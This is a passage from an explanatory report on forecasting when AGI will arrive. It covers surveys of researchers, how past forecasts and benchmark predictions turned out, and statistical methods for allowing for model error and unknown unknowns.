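In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. The reaction required an element that gives off more than one neutron for each one it absorbs, and he didn't know which element did this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, though they weren't looking for a chain reaction. The next year Szilard helped to warn the American government about atomic weapons. According to the book's website, he could not have predicted then that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, although he had understood the principle before anyone else.

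The first wait, from 1933 to 1938, depended on a chance discovery, and the second depended on a wartime government paying for huge factories. People who think current methods are enough for AGI believe AI has reached the equivalent of 1939, while LeCun would put it nearer 1933. The weapon was possible in both years, but Szilard couldn't have given its date in either. Being close to the work doesn't necessarily make the date easier to predict. Wilbur Wright once said gloomily that powered flight was a thousand years away, and he and his brother flew about two years later.

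A simple model shows what missing discoveries do to a forecast. Suppose AGI needs k more discoveries, one after another, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Then

average wait = k / λ

standard deviation = √k / λ

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible waits spread around the average. Counting the transformer and reasoning training as two major discoveries since mid-2017 gives a rate of roughly one every five years, or λ = 0.2:

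| Discoveries still needed | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 19 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 5.5 years | 13 years | 27 years | 15 years |

Each extra discovery adds five years to the average wait and widens the range. The 80% interval covers 11 years with one discovery missing and 21 years with three. The total wait is shorter if researchers can look for all the discoveries at once. Three independent searches that average five years each take an average of 9.2 years to all finish when run at once, compared with 15 when run one after another.

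The search for a missing discovery can also overlap with the building of data centres. Suppose everything else will be ready in four years and one discovery is missing. There is a 55% chance that somebody will have made it by then, so the median date for AGI stays at four years. But the date by which AGI is 90% likely to have arrived moves from four years to 11.5. A forecaster who reports only the median would publish the same number whether or not they accounted for the missing discovery.

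Nobody knows how many discoveries are missing. Ord says there may be one more layer of ability for AI to master, or ten. If zero, one, two and three missing discoveries are equally likely, and everything else is ready, the average wait is 7.5 years, with a 25% chance of no wait and a 10% chance of more than 19 years. The standard deviation is 8.3 years, larger than for exactly one missing discovery (5 years) or exactly two (7.1 years), because the forecaster is unsure of the number as well as the timing.

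Waiting doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer in this model. Suppose ten years pass without AGI, and the forecaster can't tell which discoveries made in that time were needed. The average remaining wait is then 7.8 years, slightly longer than at the start, because the absence of AGI shows that at least one discovery was missing originally and makes three the most likely original number.

The rate of discovery is as uncertain as the number of discoveries still needed. Two discoveries in nine and a half years give an 80% confidence interval of one every two years to one every 18. Counting Chinchilla scaling as a third would raise the estimated rate, while starting the count before the transformer would lower it. The rate may also be changing as AI takes over more research. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled supports this, though METR warned that the public has to rely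 on its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Globaia. If fundamental discoveries also came twice as fast, every wait in the table would halve. But a laboratory can double its progress through better data, faster coding and more experiments without making fundamental discoveries any sooner.

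## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody knows how many discoveries AGI still needs, so any predicted date rests partly on the forecaster's judgement. There is little evidence of how good that judgement is, because the median dates in the main surveys and models all lie in the future. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But forecasters have revised their dates many times, and some of their predictions about benchmarks and trends can now be checked. In those predictions, expert panels mostly underestimated progress, while several company leaders and the *AI 2027* forecasters overestimated it.

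### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest of four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The earlier surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, and at least 264 of its experts and superforecasters took part in the April and May 2026 round. The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few named forecasters.

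| Event | Forecaster | Latest 50% date | Earlier 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines beat people at every task | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2042 | 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022), 2047 (in 2023) |
| Machines can fill every occupation | The same survey | 2098 | about 2116 (in 2016), 2164 (in 2022), 2116 (in 2023) |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | |
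| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| "Weak" and "strong" AGI, defined by lists of abilities | Metaculus users, 2025 | about 5 years away | about 50 years away |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 | late 2029, then mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 | early 2032, then mid-2030 |

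Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers expected machines to beat people at every task moved only two years earlier, to 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, it moved 12 years earlier, to 2047. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of the earlier rounds, so new wording can't explain the jump. The expected dates for most of the narrower milestones also moved earlier. For example, the expected wait for AI that could write a New York Times bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030, according to AI Impacts.

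A forecaster's median date for AGI should normally move later as years pass without AGI, because the early dates are ruled out. The invented forecaster from the start of this report had a median of 2032, which would move to 2037 if 2027, 2028 and 2029 passed without AGI and nothing else changed. The researchers' median instead moved earlier in all three later surveys, so the speed of AI progress probably surprised them, though each survey also had different respondents.

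Researchers' forecasts of when every occupation will be automated have moved both earlier and later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 was 100 years, or about 2116. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2164. The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because the 2022 figure comes from pooling all the answers into a single curve, but researchers clearly hadn't come to expect full automation sooner.

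The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both ways, in the space of about 16 months. Corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved Lifland's date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that by the start of 2026 his median for the similar Automated Coder was early 2032. It then moved to mid-2030 and, in August 2026, to January 2030. Much of the shift to later dates came from fixing and rebuilding the model, while most of the shift to earlier ones came from new evidence about AI. In August Lifland and colleagues called their timelines "slightly shorter" and were somewhat more confident in them.

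The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panelists more than once the broader question of how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In that time, 15% of panelists raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

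In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expects it between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the AI Impacts date. But 52% said AGI requires a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must believe both that it requires one and that it already exists or will within five years.

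### How wording changes the answer

The median dates researchers gave for AI Impacts' two questions, about every task and every occupation, were 105 years apart in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. The early dates were only ten years apart in 2023, when researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could fill every occupation by 2037. The choice of question therefore matters less to someone concerned mainly with the risk of early AGI than to someone who quotes the median.

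Forecasts of the same event can differ depending on whether a survey asks for the year in which it becomes 50% likely or the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues find that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the biggest change between two AI Impacts surveys in the date when machines were expected to be able to do every task, which moved from 2059 to 2047.

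The organisers also have to combine the answers into one forecast. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each set and combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers have median dates of 2030, 2045 and 2100. The average is 2058 but the middle one is 2045, and a newspaper could report either as the date researchers expect.

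The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a mistake of this kind. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one when judging the outcome. Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that the institute had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. If everyone is certain that exactly 20% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, the average answer is 20%, but the chance that most of the panel will choose it is zero. The institute revised its report, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* records.

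The institute's newer AGI question avoids this problem, because it asks directly for the chance that more than half the panel will agree.

### Who answers the question

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It recruited people who had published papers at six academic venues. The leading AI companies publish less and less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers (Portfolio).

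Employees of those companies may well give earlier dates. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public thought an AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery was likely by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff see new models first, but their employer benefits if their expectations come true, and their work is unusually easy to automate if it is mostly coding.

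Even experts disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation means variance, the square of the standard deviation, then giving all the experts the same best guess would reduce the standard deviation by only about 29%. A forecast that reports only how far the experts' medians differ leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

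The panel's forecasts were also much lower than company leaders' predictions. The general public gave lower forecasts than the experts on 71% of the questions, according to Portfolio.

### Forecasts that have come due

Benchmarks and trends offer a better test than AGI because people can agree on the result. The table compares several predictions with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
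|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | In 2022: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| What is the longest 80% time horizon that AI will reach by the end of 2026? | In spring 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Will AI be smarter than any human by the end of 2025? | Elon Musk: yes | No |
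| Will AI write 90% of code by 2025? | Dario Amodei: yes | No |
| Will AI agents join the workforce in 2025? | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: yes | No, on one site's verdict |
| How fast will AI progress, compared with the pace in *AI 2027*? | AI Futures Project: 100% | about 65%, later about 75% |

The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute (2025)). Measured by squared error, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for certainty in the wrong answer, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. An event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

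The time-horizon forecast went wrong much faster. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

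To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double every seven months or so. That matches the pace METR had originally measured since 2019 but is slower than its newer estimates. If the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023 had continued, the horizon would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year, and at 89 days about 11 hours. The experts seem to have expected the recent speed-up to end, or not to have taken it into account. (METR's measurements of the 80% horizon are themselves uncertain.)

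The same panel's longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028, and the public for 2037. AI would get there in September 2027 at the rate implied by the experts' forecast for the end of 2026, or around the end of January 2027 if it started from the Mythos result and progressed at METR's slowest rate. The 2030 date could still prove right if progress slows sharply, and the medians for the two questions may reflect different people's views. But the panel's shorter-range forecasts already imply a slowdown that had not begun by May, which matters to anyone using its AGI date.

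Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of the 11 predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the olympiad gold medal that the superforecasters had thought unlikely. The misses were the predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman in the table, and one by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

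Five predictions are too few to estimate how often such people are right, and these were picked for being attention-grabbing and judged by the site itself. A missed prediction can also have been only somewhat early. Anthropic, an unusually keen user of AI, reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, so Amodei's prediction of 90% may turn out to have been a year or two early at that company. The prediction about radiologists is already off by more than five years.

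It is too early to judge some of the boldest predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as expecting AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because its forecasters attached dates and numbers to many of its steps. The AI Futures Project compared these predictions with what happened and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

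The scenario has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, 33 months after its release. Stretching those months to fit the measured pace gives:

33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

33 / 0.75 = 44 months, or the end of 2028

This correction to the date is rough because most of the scenario's progress comes near the end, when AI has taken over AI research. If AI took over research late but progress then went as fast as the scenario describes, superintelligence would arrive sooner than the stretched dates. If AI sped up research less than the forecasters assumed, superintelligence would arrive later, and nobody could tell this from the grades for the early steps.

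The rise from 65% to 75% suggests that progress picked up. If both figures are averages since April 2025, AI must have advanced at more than 75% of the predicted pace between the two gradings, because the second average still includes the slower early months. However, the forecasters graded their own work and had to decide how to combine very different predictions into one percentage, so an outside grader could reasonably get a different figure.

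Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, at 65% to 75% of the forecast pace, but the forecast was closer than many people expected in 2025. A forecast of half the scenario's pace would have been too low by 15 to 25 percentage points, compared with the scenario's error of 25 to 35.

### Linked errors

One development can make many forecasts wrong at once, so resolved questions are not all separate tests of the forecasters. Reasoning training improved AI's results in mathematics and coding at about the same time, so a forecaster who had not foreseen it would have underestimated progress in both. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also revised their forecasts for most milestones in the same direction.

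Statisticians can estimate how much information linked questions contain. If n questions have equally variable errors and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average error is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones. A panel that had underestimated AI on all ten would have shown much less about its general bias than ten separate failures would. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI, but it is probably well above zero for benchmarks that test similar skills.

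It's also unclear how much errors in benchmark forecasts carry over to AGI forecasts. The experts who underestimated the olympiad result and the time horizon may also be underestimating how soon AI can do every kind of cognitive work. Or they may have misjudged only tasks that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. Making their AGI date of 2050 earlier in proportion to their benchmark errors assumes the first explanation is right.

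The coming deadlines will help only a little in judging which forecasts to trust. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines will beat people at every task by 2027, a forecast that can be checked in a year. Imagine a reader who trusts the survey and a bolder forecaster, who gave the same event a 50% chance, equally. If it doesn't happen, the survey will have given the actual outcome 1.8 times the probability that the bolder forecaster did (90% against 50%), so the reader should then put 64% on the survey and 36% on the bolder forecaster. If it does happen, the odds will be five to one in favour of the bolder forecaster.

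## Allowing for unknown unknowns

Past errors can reveal only causes that have already had an effect. An unknown unknown is a cause of error that the forecaster has not thought of and so has left out of the model. Until August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's model of how AI would speed up its own development left out the time needed to retrain AI systems after each improvement in algorithms. When Lifland and colleagues added it, the predicted acceleration became somewhat slower, and they warned that there might be similar things they hadn't thought of yet.

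In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk when it spins a roulette wheel. Someone estimating the chance that China will invade Taiwan faces Knightian uncertainty, because there are no past attempts to count. But an invasion is not an unknown unknown, since a forecaster can name it and guess its probability.

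### What a model's interval leaves out

Forecasters often get an 80% interval by running a model thousands of times with different values for its inputs, such as the growth rate of compute. Every run uses the same equations, so if an equation is wrong or missing, all the runs share the error, and the interval can be narrow and in the wrong place.

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved by almost five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, with each input at Lifland's central value. The project attributes about two of those years to new input values, including slower growth in compute and staff, and most of the other three to changes in the model's structure. The old model left out compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and it had AI speeding up research too early. Trying more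 input values in the old model would not have revealed these problems.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of error. They were writing about rare catastrophes, such as an accident at a particle collider that destroys the Earth. A scientist who calculates the chance of such an accident gives the chance only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability of an event X is

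P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure.

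The formula can be applied to AGI by analogy. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of AGI by some year, the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound, and without the model the forecaster would put the chance at 35%. Then

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.62

or 62%. Ord and colleagues say their correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities, because a small chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 10%. It matters for AGI because the chance of a serious flaw is so much larger, 40% in this example instead of one in a thousand.

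The correction for AGI can also go in either direction, whereas almost any mistake in an argument for a one-in-a-billion chance means that the true chance is higher. For AGI, the correction moves the estimate towards whatever the forecaster would believe without the model. If the same model gave only a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and the forecaster would otherwise have said 10%, the corrected figure would be 7%. Allowing for model error can therefore make both very early and very late dates more likely.

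Ord and colleagues suggest estimating whether an argument is sound by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which two pieces of software used different units.

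A forecast of AGI might use the theory that ability depends on effective compute, and a model that assumes a particular curve for time horizons. The calculations can also be wrong, and titotal found a bug of this kind in the *AI 2027* code. If the forecaster gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 94% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is 60%.

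The weak point is the 35% chance of AGI by that year if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest term to estimate. A value of 10% would lower the answer to 52%, and 60% would raise it to 72%.

Forecasters usually make the correction by judgement instead. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. In August 2026 Halstead thought his model's chances of an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He would get the same results by giving the model a 75% chance of being sound and assuming that, if it is unsound, the chances are about 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. He had several reasons for the cuts besides unknown unknowns, so these figures only show roughly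 how large an allowance he made.

### Forecasting from the years without AGI

Another approach is to use no model of AI at all, so that no mistake in one can spoil the forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has and hasn't happened. The rule works as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure before the count began. After N years of AI research without AGI, it gives

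chance in the next year = 1 / (N + 2)

chance within m years = m / (N + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year, a 12% chance in the next ten, and even odds by about 2097.

The rule works badly at the start of a project. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. The second figure also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises it to 99%.

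Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they add a little common sense to Laplace's rule, mainly by lowering the chance of success in the first year. He set that chance at about 1 in 300 after considering how long other ambitious research programmes had taken, how often technology transforms society and how quickly mathematicians solve famous conjectures. He thought all these comparisons were fairly weak.

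With this starting value, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to be very hard learns little from its absence. The chance of AGI arriving in the next ten years is 2.6%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

Davidson also changed the starting date and what counts as an attempt, or "trial". In 2021 he calculated these chances of AGI by 2036:

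| Start of the count | What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1650, when philosophers began to treat reasoning as a system of symbols | One year | 2.3% |
| 1945, the first digital computer | One year | 4.1% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | One year | 4.2% |
| 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | One year | 4.8% |
| 1956 | A 1% increase in total research work so far | 8% |
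| Half the weight on a recent start | A 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run | 15% |

The starting date makes little difference if it is after 1945, but the choice of what counts as a trial can more than triple the estimate. If trials are defined by growth in research or compute, one calendar year can contain many of them when that growth is fast. The chance assigned to the first year matters even more. If each year from 1956 counts as one trial, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

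Even a method that avoids predicting how AI works may need a forecast of inputs such as compute. Davidson's lower compute assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, developers passed this level in 2025, about 11 years earlier than assumed.

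The framework's greatest weakness is how much evidence it ignores. It takes into account that AGI does not exist yet, but not whether the best AI can barely play draughts or can write most of a company's code. Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. In late 2026 the same omission could make them too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) advises against using the framework when someone knows what fraction of the work is done, although that is hard to measure for AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy goes further and calls the method useless, because there is no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate.

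Laplace's rule may be more useful for estimating when a trend will break. METR's time-horizon trend goes back to 2019. After seven years without a break, the rule gives an 11% chance of one in the next year and 27% within three years, without anyone needing to identify the cause. The AI Futures Project uses a similar rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. But someone who thinks the trend changed in 2024 would start counting from then, which raises the chance of a break in the next year to about 20%.

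### Widening the interval to match past errors

Forecasters can also assume that their next error will be about as large as earlier ones. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index trend from April 2024 gave a forecast of 45 months for AI to reach a score that it reached in 24, making the forecast wait 1.9 times the actual one. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Its forecasters put actual progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the date and the measures used, so its milestones have taken up to 1.5 times as long as predicted.

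Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 expects AGI in six years. Dividing and multiplying the wait by 1.9 gives a range from early 2030 to early 2038. If the next error is of the same kind as n earlier ones, the chance that it is larger than all of them is

1 / (n + 1)

When a forecaster has only two earlier errors to work from, there is a one in three chance that AGI will arrive outside this range. An 80% interval requires at least four comparable errors, and a 90% interval requires at least nine.

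Comparable errors are hard to find. Both examples cover a couple of years of progress, and errors over ten years may be larger or may partly cancel out. The two periods also overlap, so the errors are not fully independent. Kokotajlo used the grading of *AI 2027* to adjust his date instead of his interval. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. As a result, he moved his own forecast one month earlier.

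### Mixing several forecasts

Different people leave out different things, so a mixture of their forecasts may be safer than any one of them. The simplest method is to average the probabilities for each year. Take three invented forecasters:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Middle | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 40% | 65% |
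| Average | 30% | 50% | 70% | 84% |

The average and the middle forecaster have the same median, 2035, but the average gives a higher chance of AGI by 2030 (30% against 25%) and of no AGI by 2060 (16% against 10%). In a footnote to the forum version of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, one writer describes a similar effect from giving weight to other people's views. Doing so widened the writer's distribution and moved its median later, but also raised the chance of very early AGI.

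Taking the median answer to each question loses some of this spread. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it comes before 2100. The 26 years between these dates mostly reflect a typical expert's uncertainty. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. If that also holds for this question, combining the experts' full forecasts would make the gap about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 37 years.

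Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to hold a broad distribution instead of choosing a side. But combining forecasts cannot allow for a cause that every forecaster has left out. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead disagree by decades about the latest plausible date for an Automated Coder, yet all three assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An average of their forecasts would therefore include no chance of a deliberate slowdown. Combining forecasts also requires a judgement about how much weight to give each forecaster, even if the weights are equal.

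### Whether surprises delay or hasten AGI

Many people allow for the unforeseen only by moving the date later. They have good reason to move it later, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even after similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. People tend to imagine the plan going well and leave out the problems they can't picture.

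In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter joked that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take this rule, which he called Hofstadter's law, into account. His example was computer chess. Early AI researchers had thought a computer would be world champion within ten years, but ten years later the goal seemed more than ten years away. Forecasts of human-level AI by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec also slipped. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

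A project with many necessary parts is also easier to delay than to speed up. If AGI needs three things that are each expected to take four years, and one of them takes six, AGI arrives two years late. If one takes only two years, AGI still takes four because of the other two. The mistakes the AI Futures Project has found in its models fit this pattern. The missing retraining time, the neglect of experiment compute and the bug in the code all made progress look too fast.

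However, the planning fallacy mainly affects people who imagine the steps of their own plan. A forecaster who extends a measured trend has already included the failed experiments and late deliveries of past years, because they slowed the progress that was measured. Adding a delay for ordinary setbacks would count them twice. Hofstadter's law can't hold forever either, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

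Since 2020, surprises such as reasoning models have more often brought forecasts of AGI forward than pushed them back. Over five years, Metaculus users cut their expected wait for AGI by about 45 years. A later model by Davidson originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

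Lifland's own allowance illustrates the difficulty. When one of the *AI 2027* models gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he chose 2030 instead, and he was glad he had. In December 2025 he made another allowance, moving his date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Eight months later, new evidence and changes to the model had brought his median to January 2030, even earlier than the late-2030 date he had thought too early. The comparison is imperfect because the newer forecast explicitly assumes no deliberate slowdown, and nobody will know which date was better until an Automated Coder exists.

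Unforeseen events can speed up AGI as well as delay it, though for some forecasts delay is a reasonable guess. A forecaster whose model leaves out many practical steps should probably move the date later, but one relying on a panel of experts who have repeatedly underestimated AI has less reason to do so. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his median and widened his distribution in both directions, with about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

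Unforeseen events make the average arrival date later even if they are equally likely to halve the wait for AGI or double it. A six-year wait would become either three years or twelve, for an average of seven and a half.

### Whether these allowances are arbitrary

A sceptic can object that the numbers in these corrections have no real basis. Nobody has measured the 60% chance that a model of AGI is sound, and Halstead could have cut his forecast by five or 20 percentage points instead of ten. A forecaster who dislikes a model's answer could choose an allowance that gives the answer they want.

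*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection to estimates of the danger from AI by comparing them with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough probabilities from experts. The same applies to someone who must plan for AGI without knowing its date.

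Leaving out the allowance amounts to assuming a 100% chance that the model is sound, and that number has less support than 60%. In the earlier example, suppose critics accept any chance from 40% to 80% that the model is sound, and any chance from 20% to 50% of AGI by that year if it isn't. The corrected forecast then ranges from 44% to 74%, which is wide but entirely below the model's 80%.

Ord and colleagues also consider that their own method may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million. The effect is smaller for AGI. A reader who thinks the correction from 80% to 62% has only an even chance of being right should still lower the forecast to 71%.

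The choice of numbers is still subjective, and forecasters can use the allowance to reach a date they favour. This is easier to notice when they publish the model's original date beside the adjusted one. Lifland publishes both and lists the adjustments he considered, so a reader who finds his reasons for mid-2032 unconvincing can use the model's date of late 2030 instead.

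## How useful a single predicted year is

A forecaster who accounts for all these uncertainties ends up with a wide range of possible dates, but most readers will remember one year. That year can be good enough for comparing forecasters or setting a deadline. But even if the forecast is sound, a single year can mislead anyone choosing between projects that take different lengths of time.

### What one number hides

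In his essay for Forethought, Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of early dates, he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

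Ord also divided this distribution by US presidential term:

| Arrival | Chance |
|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who prepared only for the likeliest term would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

Ord's own distribution is wider. It is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. As mentioned above, his median is 2038 and his interval runs from three to a hundred years. He also gives about a one in five chance of such AI within five years. He thinks a policymaker who understood either distribution would conclude that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. He admits this undersells the forecast, but thinks it is a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

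People can also appear to disagree when they are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Ord agrees with both those worried about AI, who tend to stress that the world could change within a few years, and more conservative people, who stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

Kokotajlo's distribution is already out of date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. The earlier distribution had placed roughly 15% of the probability before 2028. A reader who remembered only the median of 2030 could not tell how large this change was.

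### Whether disagreement calls for a wide distribution

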